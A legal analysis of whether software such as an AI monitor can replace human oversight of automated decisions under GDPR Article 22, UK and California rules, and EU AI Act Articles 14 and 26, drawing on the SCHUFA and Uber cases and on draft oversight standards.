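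| Approving authority | Left to national law | Federal Motor Transport Authority for the vehicle, another authority for the roads | Secretary of State |
| Operating domain | The country whose rules the system meets | An approved network of roads | Locations and circumstances named in the authorisation |
| Responsible party | Left to national law | Keeper, manufacturer and a natural person as technical supervisor | Authorised self-driving entity, plus a licensed operator if nobody is in charge |
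| In force in late 2026 | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |

The technical standard determines what a system must do for the driver requirement to be "deemed to be satisfied". Without a standard, a legislature would be declaring that a car has a driver without knowing whether anything drives it properly. NHTSA's difficulty with the mirrors shows that a standard also needs a test. The UK benchmark is easy to understand but hard to measure, since serious crashes are rare and a careful driver might go a lifetime without one. The draft principles are meant to make the benchmark more concrete by describing how careful drivers behave, such as by anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions.

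When an authority must approve a vehicle, the company that profits from it is not the only judge of whether it meets the standard. The authority can also withdraw its approval. The Secretary of State needs only to suspect that a vehicle no longer passes the test and can then suspend the authorisation. This matters because an update can change a vehicle's software overnight. German law requires the federal authority's consent before anyone uses a modification made after approval.

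Limiting where the vehicle may operate keeps the legal fiction from extending far beyond the evidence. A shuttle's good record on eight kilometres of suburban road is little evidence that it can handle mountain passes in snow. By contrast, a person can pass a forty-minute driving test in one town and be licensed to drive almost anywhere, which is tolerable because people generalise well enough from one setting to another. Regulators in both countries evidently do not assume that software can generalise as well.

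Once the deeming rule allows a car to operate without a human driver, a traffic court has no driver to fine. The law then needs a responsible party that can be made to pay, fix the fault and lose the right to operate. The UK places these burdens mainly on companies. Germany does too, but it also requires a named human who can act during the journey. German law therefore removes the driver but keeps human oversight, so it only partly supports replacing an overseer with software.

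This design would be harder to apply to AI oversight than it was to driving. The law already described a good driver, and police, insurers and courts had decades of experience in recognising bad driving. Nobody has a comparable description of the competent and careful employee who reviews credit scores, so a regulator that wanted to hold the bank's monitor to that benchmark would first have to find out how well such employees do the job.

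## Data-protection rules on decisions made solely by automated means

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, but allows them in the cases it lists. A bank can therefore sometimes leave lending decisions to software without the law having to treat the software as a person. Driverless cars were different because the Vienna Convention required every vehicle to have a driver, so governments needed a rule deeming that requirement to be met.

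### The restriction and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right not to face solely automated decisions that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although the article is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if no customer objects.

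The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may make a decision solely by automated means if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, but the CJEU has held that those safeguards must include the same rights.

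Under this right, human intervention can come after the decision and only when the affected person asks for it, whereas the human involvement that would keep a decision outside Article 22 has to come before the decision in every case. The bank with the automated monitor has no human involvement in its ordinary decisions, but its employees open files when customers complain, so it may already have the beginnings of a system for human intervention.

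### Why a second AI does not help

The bank's decisions are still solely automated even if its monitor does the work of a human reviewer, because regulators define automation by the absence of human involvement. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, describes automated decisions in *Automated decision making, profiling and Online tracking* as ones that a computer system takes "without human input". Ireland's Data Protection Commission similarly defines automated processing as processing "without human intervention" in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. A monitor only adds more processing by computer, and so would a third system that checked the monitor.

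The bank would still have to provide a person if it argued instead that the monitor is functionally equivalent to one. It could point out that the monitor guards against errors and discrimination, which the GDPR's preamble addresses. But when the CJEU listed the safeguards that a law authorising automated decisions must contain, it included human intervention as well as measures against errors and discrimination. A good monitor could help to prevent errors and discrimination, but it would not meet the requirement for human intervention.

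Functional equivalence worked for "writing" because the law prescribed a form and another medium could do the same job. That reasoning does not apply to Article 22, which defines the decisions it restricts by the absence of human involvement, however good the software is.

The bank has a better argument under the exceptions. It could claim that automated scoring is necessary for its loan contracts because it receives 10,000 applications a day. EU regulators accept in their guidelines that routine human involvement can be impractical at high volumes, but they also expect a company to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. If a rival of the same size has employees review every proposed refusal, the bank will find it harder to show that full automation is necessary. The bank could also try to rely on consent, but consent must be freely given, and applicants have little freedom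 if the bank will not consider anyone who declines.

If an exception applies, the decision is lawful even though no person took part in it. The bank would be in the same legal position without the monitor, provided its other safeguards were adequate, so the monitor is not a legal substitute for a person. The bank must also tell applicants that it uses automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The exception applies only to Article 22, so it would not release the bank from the separate oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act.

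### What the regulators expect of a reviewer

A company may be tempted to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the software produces. The main guidance on this is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. The EDPB still includes them in its list of *Endorsed WP29 Guidelines*. The guidelines do not bind courts, but courts and regulators use them.

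Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* summarises the 2017 draft's test for human oversight, which must be meaningful and not a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including any the affected person has added. The campaign group Privacy International (2017) welcomed the draft's warning that a company cannot escape the rules "by fabricating human involvement".

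To meet this test, a person must do more than be present or hold a veto. An employee who sees only the score and a green or red light has not assessed the relevant data, even if she has full authority to overrule the system. An employee who reads the whole file but must ask a manager before departing from the score lacks that authority.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a person may have made the final decision, but at a different company. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks and other clients. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused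 to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

OQ complained to Hesse's data-protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, its first interpretation of Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes.

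The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only where there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The CJEU concluded that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

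The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score, and the lender generally would not have the information to explain it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The judgment did not ban credit scoring. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. It had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

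The judgment matters for any company that has an employee review software's output. If the bank bought its scores from an agency and an employee refused nearly everyone with a low one, the agency's scoring would still fall under Article 22, even though she signed the refusals. How far the reasoning extends to a bank that calculates its own scores is less clear, since the court stressed that three parties were involved and that the applicant might get an explanation from neither the agency nor the bank. But a finding that low scores nearly always led to refusal would equally undermine such a bank's claim that its employees made up their own minds.

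### Uber: checks that nobody could show were real

Uber's process did involve people, and the dispute was about what they had done. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company argued that software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to consider other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings.

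The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021. The law firm De Clercq reports that the court relied on Uber's statement that specialists investigated each signal and that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different result for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that Uber had not shown the work of its risk team in Kraków to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a first warning and based its decision on that conversation.

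The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and BDK Advokati report that the court found the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible.

The two courts considered much the same procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that Uber had followed it and that it had made a difference. A manual telling employees to think independently would be weak evidence for the bank. Records of which documents a reviewer opened, how long she spent on them, and how often she departed from the score would be stronger.

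The interview is a less certain guide to whether a person exercised judgment, because a company can hold one after it has made up its mind. But it did give the driver a chance to explain himself, which the bank's monitor does not offer and which is part of what the dignitary role of a human decision-maker requires.

*Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers over suspected fraud and for suspending or permanently removing them over low customer ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies ever automating permanent removals, according to a Reuters extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and it told Reuters that it would appeal (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million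 for automating driver suspensions*).

### Newer tests in the UK and California

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with four new articles. Under Article 22A in the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

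The Act puts into statute an idea that the EU has only in guidance and case law, but it does not define "meaningful". Whether human involvement is meaningful also matters less under the Act, because a UK company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to fully automate most decisions that do not use sensitive data. The company must inform the affected people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

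The new Article 22D allows the responsible minister, subject to approval by both houses of Parliament, to specify cases in which "there is, or is not, to be taken to be meaningful human involvement". The minister could, for instance, provide that a reviewer who sees only a score is never meaningfully involved. The wording does not expressly prevent the minister from providing that an approved AI monitor counts as human involvement, but a court might well hold that a power to clarify what human involvement is does not extend to cases in which no human is involved. The minister's separate power over safeguards is narrower, because regulations under it may not amend the article that guarantees human intervention.

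California's privacy agency took the opposite approach to drafting in regulations it completed in September 2025. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. A tool falls outside this definition if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use its output, analyses the output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A second AI cannot be the human reviewer, even if it does these things well.

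California also permits full automation. A business must generally give notice and let people opt out, but in many cases it doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. These rules might not apply to the bank, because California's privacy statute exempts personal data already covered by the federal financial privacy law.

| | EU | United Kingdom | California |
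|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer must know | Enough to be competent to change the decision | Not specified | How to interpret and use the output |
| What the reviewer must examine | All the relevant data | Not specified | The output and any other relevant information |
| What the reviewer must be able to change | The decision | Not specified | The decision, on the basis of her own analysis |
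| Source of the test | Guidelines and court rulings | Statute, with a power to add detail | Regulations |
| Fully automated decisions | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Generally allowed with safeguards, but restricted for sensitive data | Allowed with notice and an opt-out or another permitted arrangement, such as a human appeal |
| Date of application | 25 May 2018 | 5 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using the technology |

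California's test is the easiest to check because a regulator can ask for a reviewer's training records, look at what her screen shows and find out whether she has ever changed a result. The UK's looser wording may allow unusual arrangements, but a company cannot be sure that its arrangement qualifies until the minister makes regulations or courts decide cases. None of the three tests sets a minimum time for reviewing each file or a minimum rate of disagreement with the software.

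The EU may also amend Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already in force. The proposal would rewrite the prohibition as a list of permitted cases and specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The rival's use of human reviewers would then no longer count against the bank. The EDPB (2026) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package in February. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), negotiations were still under way in July, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027. The present Article 22 applies until the changes become law.

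### Do these rules invite token review?

Critics argue that such rules encourage companies to employ people mainly to satisfy them. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto warn that human involvement in EU technology law may only look like oversight. They think it is unclear whether human intervention under Article 22 corrects anything or is largely symbolic. They also object to the assumption that a human check is better simply because it is human. They say this assumption can protect bad practices and lead lawmakers to ignore improvements from well-designed automation.

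The bank example shows the incentive. Suppose the bank's software proposes to refuse 1,500 of the day's 10,000 applications, and a proper review of each refusal takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would require 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 full-time reviewers. If the bank employs three, they have less than a minute for each file. Even if they are competent, have full authority and can see every document, they may do little more than click to confirm the refusals.

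A token reviewer can even leave the customer worse off than no reviewer. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, an article on the Uber rulings and a related case against the ride company Ola, the Dutch legal scholar Metikoš (2023) criticises the Amsterdam court for limiting the right to an explanation of an algorithm to solely automated decisions. On the court's reading, a company that adds a person to the process may no longer have to explain an algorithm that still largely determines the decision. Metikoš prefers the view of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated.

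The reply to the critics is that courts look at what the person actually did. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept that two employees and a protocol were enough human involvement, and the CJEU examined the score behind the lender's decision as well as the formal decision itself. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, emphasises that the appeal court overturned the earlier ruling on this point. A company that relies on token review therefore takes a legal risk, and the fine against Uber shows how large that risk can be.

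This reply is convincing about cases that reach a court, but few do. The Uber drivers had a union's support and still lost in the lower court. The Dutch fine, for events from 2018 to 2022, followed a complaint that a French human-rights group made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. An individual loan applicant will rarely have such help, and if her refusal letter has an employee's name on it, she has little reason to suspect that nobody read her file.

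Stricter scrutiny also cannot guarantee good review. Experiments on automation bias have found that someone can read the whole file, have the power to change the result and still defer to the software. Such a review could satisfy Article 22, because it requires a person to take a real part in the decision, not to be more accurate than the machine.

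## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: which oversight tasks software may perform

A high-risk system can make most of its decisions alone and still comply with Article 14 of the AI Act, provided a person could have stepped in. Article 14 therefore allows software a much larger role than Article 22 of the GDPR, which depends on whether a person took part in the decision. Monitoring software can look for errors, explain scores and even halt the system, as long as people can use its findings to oversee the system themselves.

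The bank has to follow these rules because credit scoring that can deny someone a loan is a high-risk use, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Hiring more reviewers would not change that classification, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a precondition for complying with the high-risk rules, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

### What the provider builds and whom the deployer assigns

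Article 14 mainly binds the provider, who must design the system with appropriate "human-machine interface tools" for the overseers. Under paragraph 3 in the European Commission's consolidated text, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

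According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines. The deployer may organise its own staff and resources as it likes to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the instructions require trained staff to review alerts, a bank that sends the alerts to a second AI instead is breaking the instructions, and perhaps also its duty to assign people.

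The bank is both provider and deployer if it developed its scoring system itself. A deployer can also become a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If the bank bought its scoring system, adding a monitor that reverses scores might be a substantial modification. The bank would then also be responsible for designing the combined system so that people can oversee it.

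Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how the system operates, but for financial institutions this duty "shall be deemed to be fulfilled" if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law. If those rules let the bank monitor its systems with software, the AI Act requires no further monitoring. The bank must still assign oversight to natural persons, because that duty is in a separate paragraph and has no such exception.

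### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable the human overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Software can help with each of these tasks, but more with some than with others.

| What the person must be able to do | What software can do | What the text leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | Check every output, detect anomalies and raise alerts | Understanding what the system cannot do, and dealing with the cause of an alert |
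| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Produce deliberate errors in tests and count how many the person catches | The awareness itself |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Show which factors lowered a score | Working out what the score means in this case |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Recommend a reversal, and carry it out when the person agrees | The decision, "in any particular situation" |
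| (e) Intervene in the system or bring it to a safe halt | Stop the system automatically when figures leave a set range | The power to stop it for reasons the software does not detect |

The case for using software is strongest for detection. An employee reading files one by one would not notice that refusals from a particular postcode had risen by 2 percent in a month. The Act's preamble supports this use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, high-risk systems should, as appropriate, include mechanisms that "guide and inform" the overseer about whether, when and how to intervene. An alert is one such mechanism. But the recital assumes that a person then makes an informed decision, so an alert sent only to another program does not serve the purpose.

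Software can also do much of the explaining, since item (c) mentions "interpretation tools". A program that lists the reasons for a refusal could be one of these tools, provided those reasons actually led to the refusal. A plausible but wrong explanation would leave the reviewer less able to interpret the score than no explanation.

To address automation bias, Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends a "forced error" mode in a non-binding guide, AESIA (2025). The system deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment, and the deployer records whether people notice. In one example, an insulin pump's software proposes a dose that does not fit the patient's blood values. The doctor should spot this, mark it as an error and enter the right dose. The agency advises against using the mode in live operation, where it could cause real mistakes.

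Overriding is the oversight task that software can take over least, because a person must be able to override the system in situations that nobody planned for. Adding a monitor also gives people one more thing to oversee. If the bank's monitor reverses a score by itself, the system as a whole has produced a different output, and the person must be able to override that one too.

An automatic stop is a useful addition to the person's stop button. The bank could set its monitor to halt scoring whenever the refusal rate, normally 15 percent, passes 25 percent within an hour. But an employee might learn from a phone call that a supplier has sent the wrong income data while every figure on the monitor still looks normal, so she must be able to stop the system herself. The halt must also leave the system in a safe state, which for the bank probably means holding applications for staff rather than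 refusing them all.

### Why the Act does not require approval of each output

*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces Article 14 to a 2020 White Paper in which the Commission considered several forms of oversight. The strictest is prior approval, where an output has no effect until a person has reviewed and validated it. In another, the output takes effect at once and a person can revise it later. The White Paper also described people who monitor a running system and can correct it or switch it off, and design limits that make the system hand a decision to a human.

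Article 14 imposes the strictest form only on remote biometric identification.

One reason is probably the range of systems the article has to cover. The Commission's list of high-risk uses includes exam scoring and software that sorts job applications, but also safety components in transport networks and robot-assisted surgery. A teacher can approve an exam mark before the student receives it, but a safety component that has to react in a tenth of a second would be useless if it had to wait for approval. A rule that people must be able to intervene, to a degree that suits the risk, can apply to all of these systems.

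A rule that lets an employee intervene on any score without requiring her to approve every one can also direct her attention better. She can spend an hour on the file that looks wrong instead of spreading her time evenly across files that are mostly fine. The danger is that she never intervenes and nobody finds out whether she could have. Article 14(1) addresses this by requiring that people can "effectively" oversee the system, so a regulator can ask whether she had enough information and time to use her powers.

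The Spanish guide is stricter than the Act. It acknowledges that a person often cannot approve every action when there are very many, but it says that approval of each action is usually recommended for high-risk uses, even at high volume. It does not particularly recommend reviewing decisions afterwards, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. In its example of software that proposes amounts of public aid, an official looks at each family's application. If the bank followed this advice, it would have to hire the reviewers it hopes to do without. Article 14 does not require this, but the bank may still need to involve a person in each decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if none of that article's exceptions applies.

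### The case for a very small human role

The bank's lawyers could cite several parts of the text to support leaving almost all oversight to the monitor. The stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, and a good monitor does that. Article 14(3) lets a provider rely on built-in measures alone, and a monitor can be a built-in measure. The measures have to be commensurate with the risk, and the provider has to enable people to oversee the system only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Recital 73 also favours operational constraints that the system itself cannot override.

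The article's history also supports the bank's case. The Commission's White Paper adopted guidelines from an expert group that saw human oversight as one safeguard among several. Griesel and Matschak read these guidelines to mean that intensive testing could make up for a lack of human supervision. On this view, if the bank could show that its monitor catches more errors than its staff would, it might need only one trained employee, who sets the monitor's thresholds, reads the daily figures and can shut everything down.

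The opposing argument rests on the words "effectively overseen by natural persons". They identify who does the overseeing, and the measures in paragraph 3 exist to make that possible. A built-in monitor therefore helps people oversee the system, however much of the work it does. "As appropriate and proportionate" limits how much the provider must do to equip those people, but it does not suggest that the system could have no human overseer. Under Article 26(2), which has no such qualification, deployers "shall assign human oversight to natural persons". Their freedom to organise their resources is for carrying out human oversight measures.

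Paragraph 2 also says human oversight is particularly important where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. An AI monitor that uses the same records as the scoring system looks more like an extra accuracy measure than a safeguard for when such measures fail.

The legislature also writes deeming rules when it wants them. Besides the rule on monitoring by financial institutions, it added another in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. Under the new Article 42(3), high-risk systems that satisfy certain conditions in the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products count as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements. The amending regulation contains no similar rule for human oversight.

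It does contain an equivalence test that could affect Article 14 indirectly. A new Article 2(13) allows limits on specific requirements, including human oversight, for AI in certain regulated products if another EU product law gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. This resembles functional equivalence, but it compares one law with another, whereas the bank wants to compare software with a person. It also does not cover credit scoring, which is not one of those products.

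The textual argument is stronger on whether there must be a human overseer, and the functional argument is stronger on how much of the work she must do herself. Even on the second question, Griesel and Matschak, who wrote before the Act's adoption, think proportionality gives companies limited leeway, because every system under Article 14 is already high-risk. The bank's single employee might be enough if she can find and change individual decisions. If she can only shut down the whole system, she has the ability in item (e) of the list but not the one in item (d).

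### A lender with 50,000 decisions a day

Consider a lender larger than the bank, whose system makes 50,000 decisions a day. If a person spent two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 1,667 hours, or about 208 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. If an AI monitor flagged 500 cases and people reviewed only those, the work would take about 17 hours, which two people could just about do.

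Suppose that 250 of the 50,000 decisions are wrong, and that the monitor flags 200 of these along with 300 correct decisions. As with the bank's alerts, even perfect reviewers can correct only what the monitor flags, so they miss the other 50 errors among the 49,500 unflagged decisions.

The lender could go further and let the monitor decide the flagged cases as well. It could not simply have the monitor reverse all 500, since that would correct 200 decisions and spoil 300, leaving 350 wrong, which is more than it started with. The monitor has to look at each flagged case again and choose. If it chooses correctly 90 percent of the time, it corrects 180 of the 200 errors and wrongly reverses 30 of the 300 good decisions. The total number of wrong decisions is then 100:

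- 50 that the monitor never flagged
- 20 that it flagged but failed to correct
- 30 that it made wrong

Two human reviewers who were also right 90 percent of the time would leave the same number of errors. A monitor that was right 95 percent of the time would leave 75. On these assumptions, the lender has no statistical reason to employ the reviewers, so any reason to keep them has to come from the law or from purposes that error counts do not measure.

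If trained staff review and decide the flagged applications, the lender can reasonably argue that it complies with Article 14, because nothing in the article requires staff to read the others. But they must be able to open and reverse any of the 49,500 unflagged decisions, for example when an applicant complains. To understand the monitor's limits, they also need to know roughly how much it misses.

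Random checks can show how often the monitor misses errors. If the lender hired two more people to read 500 unflagged files a day, they would find an error only about every other day (500 × 50 ÷ 49,500 ≈ 0.5), so the checks would help few individual applicants. Over 20 working days, however, they would read 10,000 files and find about ten errors. The lender could then estimate that the monitor misses an error in about one unflagged file in a thousand, and it would have a chance of noticing if that rate doubled.

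The lender could also spend some of its savings on better reviews. If it kept 20 of the 208 reviewers, they could give each flagged file about 19 minutes. They might use the time to phone the applicant, which nobody can do properly in two minutes.

The design in which the monitor decides is harder to defend because the monitor closes the 500 most doubtful cases before anyone sees them. A supervisor can formally override any of the 50,000 decisions, but she doesn't know which ones to override. The objection is not that software makes the decisions, since Article 14 already allows the scoring system to decide without approval, and it would be odd to forbid the monitor from doing the same.

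The lender could fix this by sending her a list of the 500 cases with the monitor's reasons, holding each decision for a few hours and giving her enough staff to look into the cases. The monitor would still decide by default, but people would have a real chance to intervene, which might satisfy Article 14. Without these steps, the lender would be relying on the monitor as its overseer, which the text does not allow.

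### The draft European standard on human oversight

The Act does not specify how many errors a monitor may miss or how long a reviewer needs. These details are supposed to come from technical standards, which the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. Their draft on human oversight is prEN 18229-3.

DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the draft's English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to DIN's project description, the draft is meant for any sector and mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Earlier plans combined human oversight, logging and transparency in a single standard, prEN 18229-1, but that number now belongs to a separate draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

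DIN's published contents list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Other headings concern the time available to react, the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", overload, and tests for automation bias. Further clauses follow the wording of Article 14(4) and cover how a person disregards, overrides or reverses an output and puts the system into a safe state.

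These headings show that the drafters have considered the lender's two problems, too many decisions and too little time. They do not show what the drafters decided, so a lender cannot rely on them to plan its staffing. The clause on alerts could allow review of flagged cases alone, or also require random checks of the rest. Where no person could react in time, the draft might let software act by itself within limits that people set beforehand, or it might require the provider to slow the system down or leave that function out.

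Reading the draft costs at least €105.20, the price on DIN's website. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for more openness in how the standards bodies do this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for human oversight because a technical committee may end up deciding much of what "effectively" means in practice.

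### What a presumption of conformity would and would not cover

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption of conformity that comes with a recognised standard shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities. If the lender's system has this presumption, a regulator has to show that its alerts, screens and stop button do not allow effective oversight, rather than the system's provider having to show that they do. The regulator might cite a forced-error test in which trained reviewers missed most of the planted mistakes.

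A draft standard creates no presumption of conformity. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption arises only after the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. Before publication, the Commission checks whether the standard is compatible with the Act. A standard is therefore unlikely to let software replace the human overseer, since such a clause would conflict with the words "natural persons" and give the Commission a reason to refuse recognition.

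The work is well behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the others. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the standards bodies decided to let drafts skip the final formal vote if the vote in the public enquiry is positive. The draft on human oversight could therefore move quickly, but the Commission would still have to check it afterwards.

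The presumption also applies only to requirements that the standard covers. An annex will show providers which requirements those are by matching them to the standard's clauses. If the final text does not cover monitors that decide flagged cases, a provider that follows it gets no presumption for that feature.

Most importantly for the lender, the presumption mainly protects the provider. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) applies it to the requirements in the section of the Act that contains Article 14, but the deployer's duties in Article 26 are in the next section. The July amendments call for new standards to help companies comply with both sections together with other product laws, but do not change Article 40(1). A lender could therefore buy a system that conforms to the standard and still break the law by assigning an untrained employee to oversee it.

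### How AI agents change the problem

The lender's scoring system produces one output for each application. An AI agent that handled the whole application might also collect documents, query a credit agency, ask for a missing payslip, calculate what the applicant can afford and send the offer. If this took 40 steps, 50,000 applications a day would involve 2 million steps. Checking each step for five seconds would take about 2,800 hours a day, the work of 347 people.

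Article 14 contains no special rule for agents. It applies if the agent's intended purpose is high-risk, which can be hard to determine for an agent that people can use for almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider that presents its system as broadly useful, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is taken to intend those uses too. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes high-risk uses. The amended Act's new Annex XIV lists codes for the organisations that assess whether AI systems conform to the Act. It includes "agentic AI" among the emerging technologies but does not specify how to oversee it.

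The abilities listed in Article 14(4) are harder to give a human overseer when the AI system is an agent. A reviewer who can override only the final offer may never learn that the agent misread a payslip at step 12. Withdrawing the offer also doesn't undo an email that sent the applicant's bank statements to the wrong address. Stopping the agent immediately is not always safe either. If it has cancelled a customer's old loan but not yet issued the new one, the customer is left without a loan.

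The provider therefore has to decide beforehand which steps need a person's approval and where the agent can stop without doing damage. Oversight must be commensurate with the level of autonomy, so the oversight requirements should grow as agents act more freely. AESIA likewise advises stricter checks and governance when people can exercise less oversight, other things being equal.

Constraints like those in recital 73 suit agents well. The lender could have its payment system reject any transfer above €20,000 that a person has not approved, and prevent the agent from changing that limit. Software could check all 2 million steps against such rules, while people set the rules and handle exceptions. But rules catch only the dangers that somebody foresaw. Article 14(4) also requires that people be able to detect "unexpected performance", so the lender would need someone to read complete records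 of some of the agent's work, including cases where it broke no rule.

### What automated records can prove

Under Article 26(6), deployers of high-risk systems must keep the system-generated logs under their control for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law requires. AESIA recommends recording, for each case, both the action the system proposed or took and the action the person finally chose.

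Such records can be very good evidence of human oversight. Suppose the lender's log records that the monitor flagged a refusal at 10:02, that a reviewer opened the applicant's payslips at 10:15 and that she reversed the refusal at 10:21. Uber could not produce this kind of evidence in Amsterdam. The software can collect it without effort from the reviewer. Under Recital 73, automatic log entries are a sufficient record that people have verified a biometric match, so the Act's drafters clearly did not object to machines documenting human work.

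But the log only records what happened, so keeping one does not fulfil the duty to give oversight to people who are able to exercise it. A log that shows a reviewer closing 250 files in 20 minutes, about one every five seconds, is evidence against the lender. If the monitor approved every flagged case, the log proves only that the monitor was running. The log may also make the monitor look more accurate than it is, because the 50 errors it missed appear as ordinary decisions.

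A lender can make the opposite mistake of appointing overseers without proof of what they can do. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough to document oversight under Article 26(2). A chart shows who reports to whom, but a regulator would learn more from training records, the results of forced-error tests, and a written rule that reviewers may reverse a decision without asking a manager.

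### When the rules apply and what guidance exists

Under the amending regulation, Articles 14 and 26 both apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. According to its preamble, the regulation delayed these dates because standards were late and some member states had not yet set up their national authorities.

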